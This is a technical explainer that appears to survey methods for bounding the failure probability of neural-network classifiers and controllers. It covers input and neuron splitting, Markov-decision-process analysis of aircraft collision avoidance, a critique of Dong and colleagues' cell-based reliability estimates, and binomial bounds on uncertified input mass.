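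The algorithm also allows inputs without upper or lower limits. It splits their range at zero, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded remainder has too little probability to matter. An ODD whose limits depend on each other, such as a lower top speed in rain, may not be a box. If its limits are linear, the algorithm can enclose it in a box and divide the probability of failing inside the ODD by the probability of being inside it. Boetius and colleagues leave the handling of rounding errors in the probability calculations to later work.

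### Run times and the number of inputs

The main test used ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, which have six layers of 50 neurons. The task was to find how often three of the networks violate a safety property under a uniform distribution. An ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor gave these limits:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
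|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact values come from a 2023 method that took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network. On a different ACAS Xu task, the new algorithm took 21 seconds, while a 2020 method had averaged 33 minutes per problem on better hardware.

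Progress slows as the undecided cells shrink towards the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Roughly, halving the undecided probability requires cells half as wide, and covering a boundary in *d* dimensions then takes about 2^(*d*−1) times as many cells. That is twice as many for two inputs, 16 times as many for five and 256 times as many for nine. The table fits this estimate fairly well. For network 4,3, increasing the time from one minute to one hour divided the distance between the limits by 2.6, compared with the predicted 2.8. At that rate, bringing the limits to within one in a million of each other would take about 10¹⁵ hours.

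Safer networks are easier to bound. Network 4,9 has the fewest violations of the three, so it probably has the least boundary to cover, and the gap between its limits shrank by a factor of seven over the same period. If a network never fails in the domain, there is no boundary to cover, and the only difficulty is that the algorithm's output bounds are loose. But no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. Even with a uniform distribution, the exact problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems.

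Boetius and colleagues also tested a realistic non-uniform distribution, a Bayesian network fitted to US census data. The verifier had to check whether an income classifier treats men and women similarly. It finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but did not finish within an hour with eight. Classifier size made little difference to the running time, even at 10,000 neurons. However, the larger classifiers were no better at this task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

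### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's neurons, because even a small photograph has thousands of inputs, too many to split one by one. It is designed for ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. BaB-prob picks a neuron whose incoming number could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds on the output become tighter. After enough splits, the whole network is linear in every case, and the lower and upper bounds on the probability are equal.

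The hard step is now the integration. Each case corresponds to a region with many slanted sides, and the probability of such a region under a high-dimensional Gaussian is slow to calculate, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by random sampling. By their theorems, the certificates are certain to hold if the probabilities are exact, but the certificates in their experiments hold with a confidence level, which is above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

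Each experiment adds Gaussian noise to one input that the network classifies correctly, and tests whether the network still gives the right answer with probability at least 0.95. The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes. The last column gives the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
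| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting neurons clearly scales better to large inputs, but the guarantee is weak. A success rate of 0.95 still permits one failure in 20. Because the certificate depends on random samples, running the network on noisy inputs would also give the same kind of guarantee. For example, 180 independent runs without a failure would establish a success rate of 0.95 with 99.99% confidence. BaB-prob would offer a guarantee that testing can't if it calculated the probabilities exactly. The distribution is also only noise around one image, so the result doesn't measure how often images like it occur on the road.

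### Probabilistic hulls

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also splits inputs but chooses the cuts more carefully. The method runs the network on sample inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them. This simple model divides the input space into boxes within which the outputs are similar, so its cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and leave large boxes on either side. CROWN then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe, and the algorithm samples again within the most probable undecided box.

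The samples affect only where the cuts fall. The proofs and probabilities don't depend on the samples, so the limits hold with certainty, unlike the certificates in the BaB-prob experiments. A "probabilistic hull" is one of these boxes, aligned with the axes of a Gaussian input distribution so that the box's probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The method covers Gaussian distributions only.

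On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the upper and lower limits on the failure probability were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. For network 1,6, the upper limit was 1.5% after 47 seconds. ProbStar, a 2023 method that tracks sets of inputs through the network exactly but handles only ReLU neurons, gave an upper limit of 6.6% after 316 seconds.

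A basic branch-and-bound program did not finish any of the nine within two hours. That comparison is weak evidence about the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, because the basic program always cuts the longest side. Their ACAS Xu results, which assume uniform inputs, aren't comparable either.

A controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons, was much harder. The limits were between 8 and 65 percentage points apart, depending on the network and the property. The program had set aside every region with a probability below 0.001, so the widest result left at least 650 small regions undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in the number of regions as inputs are added is still a problem for the method. They also replace the unbounded Gaussian with a large box that contains, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The remaining 10⁻⁵ counts towards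 *m*, so a box of that size cannot support a target of 10⁻⁶.

| | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Input ranges | Signs of neurons' inputs | Input ranges, guided by samples |
| Distributions | Any with a formula for the probability of a box | Gaussian in the experiments | Gaussian |
| Most inputs tested | 8 | 3,072 | 9 |
| Guarantee | Certain | Confidence level in practice | Certain |

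### Safe regions by volume

Other methods give up certainty to gain speed. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents ε-ProVe, which lists boxes where a network appears to be safe. It runs the network on random points in a box, then lists the box if every point is safe and discards it if every point is unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box in two and tests each part the same way, down to a minimum size ε.

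Suppose a share 1 − *R* of a box's volume is unsafe. The chance that *n* random points all miss the unsafe part is *R*ⁿ. With *R* = 0.995 and *n* = 3,500, it is about 2 in 100 million. Summed over 10,000 boxes, this chance is still below 0.1%, so with 99.9% confidence at most 0.5% of the volume of every listed box is unsafe. The theorem also guarantees that the list covers most of the truly safe volume, provided this volume isn't scattered in pieces close to the minimum size.

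The method is fast. For one ACAS Xu network, it took 27 seconds to find 2,462 boxes covering 97.5% of the total volume. The estimate of the safe share from a million random samples was 99.3%. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, it took about a minute to find boxes covering 64.7% of the volume, compared with a sampling estimate of 67.6%.

No verifier has proved anything about these boxes, so they are not certified regions. More seriously for a failure bound, every figure is a share of volume, which equals a probability only under a uniform distribution, so the volume outside the listed boxes is not *m* and the 0.5% is not a limit on *e*. If inputs in the unsafe part of a box are 40 times as likely as the average for that box, 20% of the inputs in that box will fail.

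An analyst who knows the density can find *m* by integrating it outside the listed boxes. To limit *e*, the program could draw its test points within each box from the input distribution instead of uniformly. The 0.5% would then be a share of probability, because the statistical theorem behind ε-ProVe holds for any continuous distribution. With 99.9% confidence, *e* would be at most 0.005, which is still 50 times the inside error of the earlier braking controller.

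### When actions change the next input

All these methods assume that the input distribution doesn't depend on the network. That is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier, because its answers don't change which signs are ahead. But a controller operates in a closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs. If a braking controller brakes slightly too late, the next gap is shorter, and a series of small errors can lead to states that a good driver would almost never reach. A density recorded with human drivers, or with an earlier version of the network, comes from a different closed loop and may not match the inputs the current network will receive.

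The meaning of failure also changes, because a single command rarely causes a collision on its own. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that most verification checks input-output rules written by a person, such as "always issue an alert if an aircraft is directly ahead", without following what happens afterwards. A controller could therefore satisfy every rule and still cause a collision, or break a rule without causing any harm.

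### Adding up the time steps

The simplest way to cover a whole drive is a union bound. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, even if the steps are strongly dependent. If each step fails with probability at most *b*, a drive of *T* steps has at least one failure with probability at most *Tb*.

At ten decisions per second and *b* = 10⁻⁵, this sum gives a bound of 0.001 for a ten-second manoeuvre, 0.006 for a minute and 0.36 for an hour. After 2.8 hours it reaches 1 and is useless. Showing a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour would require a per-step bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The sum is also too pessimistic when failures cluster, because it counts a burst of a hundred failed steps a hundred times.

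A bigger difficulty is that *b* must hold under the distribution of inputs at each step, which the controller itself helps to determine. One solution is to bound the chance of leaving the certified region. Suppose that no failure can happen while the system is in *C*, and that from any state in *C* the chance of leaving it in the next step is at most δ. Let *m*₀ be the probability of starting outside *C*. Any failure within *T* steps requires either a start outside *C* or a first departure from it at one of the steps, so

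P(failure within *T* steps) ≤ *m*₀ + *T*δ.

This bound requires only the distribution of starting states and a model of how the system moves. If the controller always keeps the system inside *C*, δ is zero and the bound stays at *m*₀ for a drive of any length. The small control tasks in the 2026 verification competition require this kind of proof. With a δ of 10⁻⁶, however, an hour at ten steps per second adds 0.036 to the bound.

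### Certifying sets of starting conditions

Another approach treats a whole episode as one input, described by its starting conditions. A program takes a cell of starting states and uses a verifier to find every action the network might choose there. It then uses a model of the motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the sets contains a collision state, the cell is certified for the whole episode.

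The failure probability per episode is then at most the probability of starting outside the certified cells. The analyst doesn't need to sum over time steps and needs a density only for starting states. Longer episodes are still harder to certify, because each calculated set is slightly larger than the true one and the excess accumulates. If every step made the set 2% too wide, it would be about seven times its true width after 100 steps and would probably include a collision that can't happen. Smaller starting cells reduce this problem but require more computation.

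Randomness is harder to handle. As Katz and colleagues describe, some proofs for aircraft collision avoidance assumed that both aircraft move exactly as predicted. Others allowed a range of accelerations, and a wide enough range usually contains some sequence that ends in a collision. The method then marks the cell as unsafe, however unlikely that sequence is. An analyst can restrict the proof to moderate disturbances and add the probability of a larger one to the bound, but that probability must also be summed over time steps. A one-in-a-million chance per step adds 10⁻⁴ over 100 steps.

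### Verified cells and a Markov decision process

Katz and colleagues keep the probabilities instead of reducing them to possible or impossible. Their two-stage method uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

In the first, a verifier finds the set *A*(*c*) of actions that the network could choose somewhere in each cell *c*. If the set contains more than one action, the program splits the cell further, down to a minimum size. The cells therefore stay large where the network always chooses the same action and are small where its choice changes.

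The second stage calculates an upper limit *V*(*c*) on the probability of an eventual collision from each cell. Cells that overlap the collision zone get the value 1. For every other cell,

*V*(*c*) = max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · max over *c*′ in *N*ᵢ(*c*, *a*) of *V*(*c*′).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th random outcome, and *N*ᵢ(*c*, *a*) contains every cell that the system could reach from *c* with action *a* and that outcome. The outer maximum assumes the worst action the network might choose in the cell, and the inner maximum assumes the worst cell that the outcome might lead to.

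For example, a robot on a slippery floor moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the worst cells it could reach from its current cell have limits of 0.02 in the chosen direction, 0.13 in two of the others and 0 in the last. The limit for this action is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.04. If the network might also choose an action with a limit of 0.06 somewhere in the cell, the cell's value is 0.06.

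The test case was an open-source system loosely based on ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, it gives one of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its inputs are the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. It uses a separate network, with five layers of 25 neurons, for each previous piece of advice. A collision here means a near miss, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

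The motion model is deliberately harsh. The aircraft responds to advice one second late, and in 20% of the steps after an alert it accelerates in the wrong direction. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability.

Katz and colleagues first made the problem smaller by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed at a rapid descent. The figures below are the highest limits for any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft are horizontally close. The program cuts a cell again if the limits of the possible next cells differ by more than the threshold.

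| Extra splitting | Cells | Time | Limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, plus cuts where the choice of action matters | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Verifying the network's advice was therefore only a small part of the task. With 340,000 cells, the program had already computed the possible actions everywhere, but it repeatedly assumed the worst case about the next cell, which made the bound useless. Dividing the whole space into cells of the minimum size would have required 236 million cells.

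Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores in 2021. It gave an upper limit of 0.0605 on the failure probability for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending rapidly and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For level flight the limit was 0.0473. These figures look high for aviation, but they include the harsh model of the pilot's response. Ordinary simulations from the same starting states gave lower but broadly similar probabilities.

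The bound of 0.0605 holds for every starting state in the model, so it doesn't require a density for how encounters begin. With such a density, an analyst could lower the bound by averaging the limits of the individual cells. For example, if 99% of encounters started in cells with a limit of 0.001 and the rest in cells with a limit of 0.0605, the bound per encounter would be about 0.0016. However, the distribution also includes the probability of each acceleration, and an error in those probabilities affects every step of the calculation.

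The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to controllers that take images. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a related method, MOSAIC, which also represents a controller and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. MOSAIC can use ranges instead of exact transition probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to know each *p*ᵢ precisely.

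## A reliability estimate built from small cells weighted by use

Branch and bound needs a formula for the input density and a proof for every safe cell. A camera classifier usually has neither, because nobody can write down the distribution of road images and verifiers often fail on regions of useful size. A workshop paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), proposed using estimates from data instead, and Dong and colleagues extended the method to images. Their reliability assessment model divides the input space into small cells and estimates how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network fails there.

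Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and let λ*ᵢ* be the probability of failure for an input in that cell. If the cells cover the domain without overlapping, then

λ = Σ *pᵢ*λ*ᵢ*.

This equation is exact. If every cell outside the certified region *C* has an error of 1, it gives the same result as the basic inequality, so upper limits on every *pᵢ* and λ*ᵢ* would give an upper limit on λ. Dong and colleagues use estimates of *pᵢ* and λ*ᵢ* instead of upper limits.

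### Four steps on a unit square

The main demonstration uses data from a student contest. Siemens asked entrants to classify points in a unit square as red or green, like signals, and to justify an upper limit on the probability of getting the next point wrong. The organisers kept the problem simple on purpose, reasoning that methods which fail here have little hope with real sensors. The assessment has four steps:

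1. Divide the square into cells narrower than the distance that separates differently labelled points, so that each cell should have a single true label. The data gave a separation distance of 0.004013. Dong and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the density by kernel density estimation, which adds up a smooth bump around each data point. A cell's probability is roughly the density at its centre times its area. Refitting the density to resampled data gives a variance.
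3. Give each cell a true label and run the classifier on random points in the cell. The share of wrong answers is the cell's estimated error, and the spread of the answers gives its variance.
4. Combine the cells.

With E for an estimate and V for its variance, the last step uses

E[λ] = Σ E[λ*ᵢ*] E[*pᵢ*],

V[λ] = Σ (E[λ*ᵢ*]² V[*pᵢ*] + E[*pᵢ*]² V[λ*ᵢ*] + V[λ*ᵢ*] V[*pᵢ*]).

If we treat λ as normally distributed, the 97.5% upper limit is E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ]. Each cell takes about 0.04 seconds, so the whole square takes roughly 42 minutes.

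### Seven assumptions

| | Assumption | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differently labelled inputs keep a minimum distance, and the data reveal it | Cells are too large and mix labels |
| 2 | The data are a random sample from the input distribution | Cell probabilities are wrong |
| 3 | All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance share one true label | Some wrong answers count as right |
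| 4 | In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | Cells without data can get the wrong label |
| 5 | Inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell | Failures at a cell's most common inputs count too little |
| 6 | All cell probabilities and errors are independent | The variance is usually too small |
| 7 | For images, the choice of regions to test is the main source of uncertainty | The variance omits errors in the densities and in the regions' error estimates |

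A bound based on certificates also needs assumptions similar to 1 to 3 if its labels and density come from data. An analyst can add an error term for each assumption and still have an upper bound.

Assumptions 4 and 5 turn the bound into an estimate. Without assumption 4, a cell with no labelled data would have to count as a certain failure. Without assumption 5, a small failing part of a cell could contain most of the cell's inputs. Assumptions 6 and 7 affect the stated uncertainty around the estimate.

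### How a cell gets its label

A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from them. If the data in a cell have different labels, the cell crosses a class boundary and the method sets its error to 1, the most cautious value possible. This rule can't apply to the data that determined the cell size, because the cells are too narrow to contain two of those points with different labels.

The true boundary probably runs through some cells. In the Siemens problem, the organiser chooses a region of the square and colours every point inside it red and every other point green, so there may be no gap between the colours. If there is none, the measured separation distance mostly reflects the number of data points. In a denser synthetic data set, it was 0.002 instead of 0.004. A boundary straight across the square passes through about 250 cells, or 0.4% of the total. With a uniform density, setting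 the error in those cells to 1 would add at most 0.004 to λ, almost as much as the published estimate itself.

Most cells contain no data. With 2,500 points, for example, at least 60,000 of the 62,500 cells would be empty. For each empty cell, the method runs the classifier on random points in the cell and treats the majority answer as correct. The estimated error is the share of minority answers, so it is zero if the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell.

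Assumption 4 is supposed to rule this out. But the cells are so small that a classifier usually gives the same answer throughout a cell, so its accuracy there is either 0 or 1. To do better than random guessing, as the assumption requires, it must then be right everywhere in the cell. The assumption therefore excludes most of the failures that the assessment is meant to find.

Suppose points are evenly spread, the true boundary is the vertical line at 0.50, and the classifier puts it at 0.52. The classifier is wrong in a strip that contains 2% of inputs and 1,250 cells. Of 2,500 data points, about 50 fall in the strip, and the method can register errors only in the cells that contain those points. It estimates λ at about 0.0008, but the true value is 0.02.

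Smaller cells make this worse. Only cells that contain data or lie on the classifier's decision boundary can have an estimated error above zero. As the cells shrink, those that do cover less of the square, so the estimate falls towards zero however bad the classifier is.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that assumption 4 is strong if the classifier does worse than random guessing in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label such regions. Setting the error of every empty cell to 1 would be safe, but here it would put the bound too close to 1 to be useful. A better option is to collect new labelled points from the input distribution and count the mistakes among those that land in empty cells. This measures the error rate there directly, just as tests outside *C* measure *r*.

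### Cells that a certificate covers in part

A formal certificate can replace random sampling within a cell, but certified regions are normally smaller than the cells. Dong and colleagues propose using the proportion of the cell that the certificate covers. As written, their method sets the cell's error equal to this proportion, which must be a mistake, because a fully certified cell would then have an error of 1. A cautious value for the error is the uncovered proportion.

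This rule is useful in two dimensions. A certified square three-quarters as wide as the cell leaves 44% of the cell uncovered, so the cell's error is at most 0.44 under assumption 5. But for an image with 784 pixels, a certified ball with 99% of the cell's radius leaves 99.96% of the volume uncovered, so partial certificates are almost useless for images under this rule.

### An upper limit below the test error

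Dong and colleagues report these results for the contest data and two other synthetic data sets:

| Data set | Cells | Test error | Estimated λ | Stated 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

All three upper limits are below the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the classifiers. But if the test points are random draws from the input distribution, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ for any classifier, robust or not, so the two figures should differ only by chance.

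Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test set was tiny. The paper doesn't give the test set's size, but a training error of 0.0005 implies more than 1,800 training points, since one mistake among fewer points would round to at least 0.0006. The published rates would fit one mistake among 2,000 training points and nine among 500 test points. If λ were 0.0049, nine or more mistakes in 500 tests would have a probability of about one in 1,000, while two or more in 111 tests would have a probability of about 10%. The 97.5% upper limit calculated directly from the 500 tests would be about 0.034, seven times the stated limit.

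The test points probably came from the same distribution as the training points. Siemens gave entrants three labelled data sets and promised the finalists only unlabelled ones, so the labelled test points presumably came from the same set as the training points.

Errors in the self-labelled cells could easily explain the gap. If the classifier were wrong throughout about 820 cells of average probability, or 1.4% of 60,000 empty cells, that would account for the missing 0.013. The other data sets also fit this explanation, since the test error is about ten times the estimate for the sparse data, where unlabelled regions matter most, and only 1.5 times the estimate for the dense data.

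The density estimate may also contribute. Its smoothing width is 0.2, or 50 cells, so some of the probability falls outside the square. For evenly spread points, about 30% would be lost, and the published formula doesn't correct for this. But a loss of that size can't explain a factor of 3.7 on its own.

Even the low estimate is above the target of 0.001 that Siemens suggested for safety-related uses. No team in the contest met that target with a theoretical argument, and more than half did worse on the later validation data than they had predicted. One student entry, *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, gives limits of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% for the three data sets and describes them as reliable but not guaranteed. These limits are for a different classifier, but all are at least 11 times the estimate of 0.0049.

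### The "variance" column

The stated upper limits are also very close to the estimates. For the contest data, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, which is a standard deviation of 0.002, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 = 0.0088. The printed limit of 0.004899 results only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. The same is true of the other two data sets, allowing for rounding. If the column contains variances, the limits would be 0.0088, 0.0156 and 0.0080, and the first two would still be well below the test error.

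A standard deviation of 0.000004 is less than 0.1% of the estimate, which is too precise for 2,500 data points. With that much data, even the proportion of inputs in one half of the square would have a standard error of about 2% of its value. The method gets a much smaller figure because assumption 6 lets the errors of different cells cancel out. But these errors are correlated, because one additional data point raises the estimated density in thousands of neighbouring cells at once.

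The formulas also understate the uncertainty in cells without observed failures. If the classifier answers correctly at 100 random points in a cell, the formulas give an error of zero with a variance of zero, but an error of up to 3% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

### From cells to a sample of images

As with the earlier methods, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five inputs, testing an equally fine grid would take more than 1,200 years. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore test a sample of regions:

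1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST digits and 16 for CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Estimate the density of the compressed data. The density at each data point becomes its weight *wᵢ*.
3. Rebuild an image from each compressed point and surround it with a ball in pixel space. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.
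4. Draw *k* balls at random, estimate the error λ*ᵢ* in each, and calculate the weighted average.

The formulas are

E[λ] = Σ *wᵢ*λ*ᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

V[λ] = (Σ *wᵢ*λ*ᵢ*² / Σ *wᵢ* − E[λ]²) / (*k* − 1).

Failures within a ball are often too rare for ordinary sampling, so the experiments use adaptive multilevel splitting. It keeps roughly the 10% of samples closest to a wrong answer, generates new samples from them, and repeats this until failures appear. Multiplying the proportions kept at each level gives the failure probability, which was 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ for one MNIST ball. A formal verifier was also tried on one ball for each of four networks, but it couldn't certify any of those balls. Dong and colleagues thought verifying all the balls would take too much computation, so none of the image results below relies on a proof.

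Two of the four networks had adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust.

| Network | Test error | Estimated λ | Balls tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 | 70,000 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 | 25,000 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 | 25,000 |

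For the normally trained MNIST network, the estimate is a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average error is higher than the test error, so the weighting probably causes the drop. Self-labelling can't explain it, because each ball takes its label from a data point.

Weighting by density is correct for a grid, where each cell appears once. Here the balls come from the data, so common kinds of image already appear more often, and weighting by density counts their frequency twice. Suppose that 90% of images are clear and 10% are smudged, and that both kinds take up the same volume in the compressed space. If the network fails on 1% of clear images and 20% of smudged ones, λ is 0.029. The weighted average counts clear images 81 times as much as smudged ones, instead of 9 times, and gives only 0.012. If the data represent the input distribution, as assumption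 2 requires, the unweighted average is the better estimate.

Uneven weights also make the variance formula underestimate the variance. If 1% of the balls had nearly all the weight, the true standard error would be about ten times the calculated one. Dong and colleagues observe that the variance fluctuates for MNIST and that the upper limit is relatively loose, and attribute both to the uneven weights.

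By contrast, the CIFAR-10 estimate for normal training overstates failures on ordinary photographs, because it describes rebuilt images with random changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, which are a harder test. Real variation, such as a change in lighting, affects many pixels together. Dong and colleagues say that the distribution within each ball should ideally reflect this.

The workshop version of the method tested the most probable cells and could optionally set the error of all untested cells to 1. This option is closer to a bound because the probability of the untested cells then serves as *m*. With images, however, the result would be useful only if the tested cells contained nearly all the probability.

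### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and docks by itself. Its YOLOv3 detector recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The autoencoder reduced each image from 196,608 numbers to 8, and the balls had a radius of 0.06. The density was fairly flat, so weighting made little difference. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, even though the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images.

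For a physical ground robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the detector's test precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and its precision on the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable.

In the ground robot study, the estimates stabilized as more balls were sampled, which shows that testing additional balls would change the average little. The average could still be wrong, and neither study compares it with the number of failures in actual missions. For a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 ordinary random samples. This agreement is stronger evidence for the sampling calculation than for the labels or the input distribution.

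In the safety argument, only the image in which an object first appears counts as an input, so that inputs are roughly independent. The failure probability is therefore per new object. It doesn't cover late detection, a wrong position or losing track of the object, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Dong and colleagues say it remains difficult to learn a high-dimensional density from sparse data, find true labels, describe the variation within small regions, detect rare failures and choose which regions to test. They suggest updating the separation distance and the density during operation, and reweighting training data that don't match real use. Bayesian methods that model the cells jointly could replace the independence assumption.

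They doubt that any other method for machine learning software is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions, but ordinary testing is. It needs independent random inputs and correct labels, but no cells, separation distance or density. About 3,000 failure-free tests would support the contest's target of 0.001 with 95% confidence. The cell method could still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, if the labels it assigns to empty cells are reliable.

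Later work has replaced individual parts of the method. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* applies a similar idea to robot controllers. It uses formal verification to check sets of possible trajectories, then combines the results, weighted by how often each task occurs. Because a proof covers every trajectory in a set, this step doesn't need to assume that trajectories are uniformly distributed within the set. The method still needs a separate source for the task frequencies.

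*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, partitions obstacle images into connected sets that the network treats alike, rather than into cells of equal size. It uses statistical tests to estimate the remaining misclassification probability. The train also has a second detector based on conventional software. If the two detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss an obstacle is the product of their individual miss probabilities, so two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. To support the claim of independence, the study compares the pixels each detector relied on.

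*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses no cells. An assessor starts with prior beliefs about the probabilities of false positives and false negatives, then updates them with the numbers of each observed in operation. The model treats successive classifications as independent, which the study describes as approximate at best, and the study uses conservative Bayesian inference to show how much the conclusions depend on this assumption. The method avoids self-labelling, but someone has to establish the correct answer for every classification it counts.

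## Estimating the uncertified mass from samples instead of a density

Estimating a density over images is hard, and errors in the estimate carry over to the bound. But the basic inequality needs only one number from the input distribution, the uncertified mass *m*, and an analyst can put an upper bound on *m* by counting how many sampled inputs fall outside the certified regions.

The analyst draws *n* independent inputs from operation, and a program checks whether each lies in *C*. Every draw has the same probability *m* of falling outside, so the number of misses, *k*, has a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of *m* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of only 5%:

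Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (*n* choose *i*) *m*ⁱ(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

*Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial ...* (Scholz, 2007) derives this bound and shows that it holds in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever the true value. With no misses, the equation becomes (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

| Draws | Misses | 95% upper limit on *m* |
|---|---|---|
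| 3,000 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 0.028 |
| 30 million | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |

The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works for photographs as well as for gaps and speeds. However, the number of draws needed grows in inverse proportion to the limit. The draws must be independent, so successive frames from one drive don't count as separate draws. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, present the same calculation as a lower limit on the probability of a verified region.

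### Regions built from the same data

The engineers must fix *C* before they draw the sample. Suppose they instead certify a small ball around each of 3,000 recorded images and then count how many of those same images fall outside *C*. Every image lies in its own ball, so the count is zero and the formula gives a limit of 0.001. The true *m* could still be close to 1, because a new photograph almost always differs from every earlier one by more than a small ε in at least one pixel.

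Milder versions of this mistake are easier to make. Engineers might certify new regions around the misses and count again with the same draws, or they might compare ten versions of *C* on one sample and report the best. The second case is simple to correct. If each version gets a limit with 99.5% confidence, all ten limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. For 3,000 draws without a miss, the limit then rises from 0.0010 to 0.0018.

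The usual remedy is to build regions around half of the data and count how many points in the other half fall outside them. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, studies ways to use every point for both purposes. One is a leave-one-out estimate, the share of points that lie outside the balls around all the other points. On average it exceeds the true *m* by at most 1/*n*. But its guaranteed accuracy is poor. With 3,000 points, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within 0.14 of *m* at 95% confidence.

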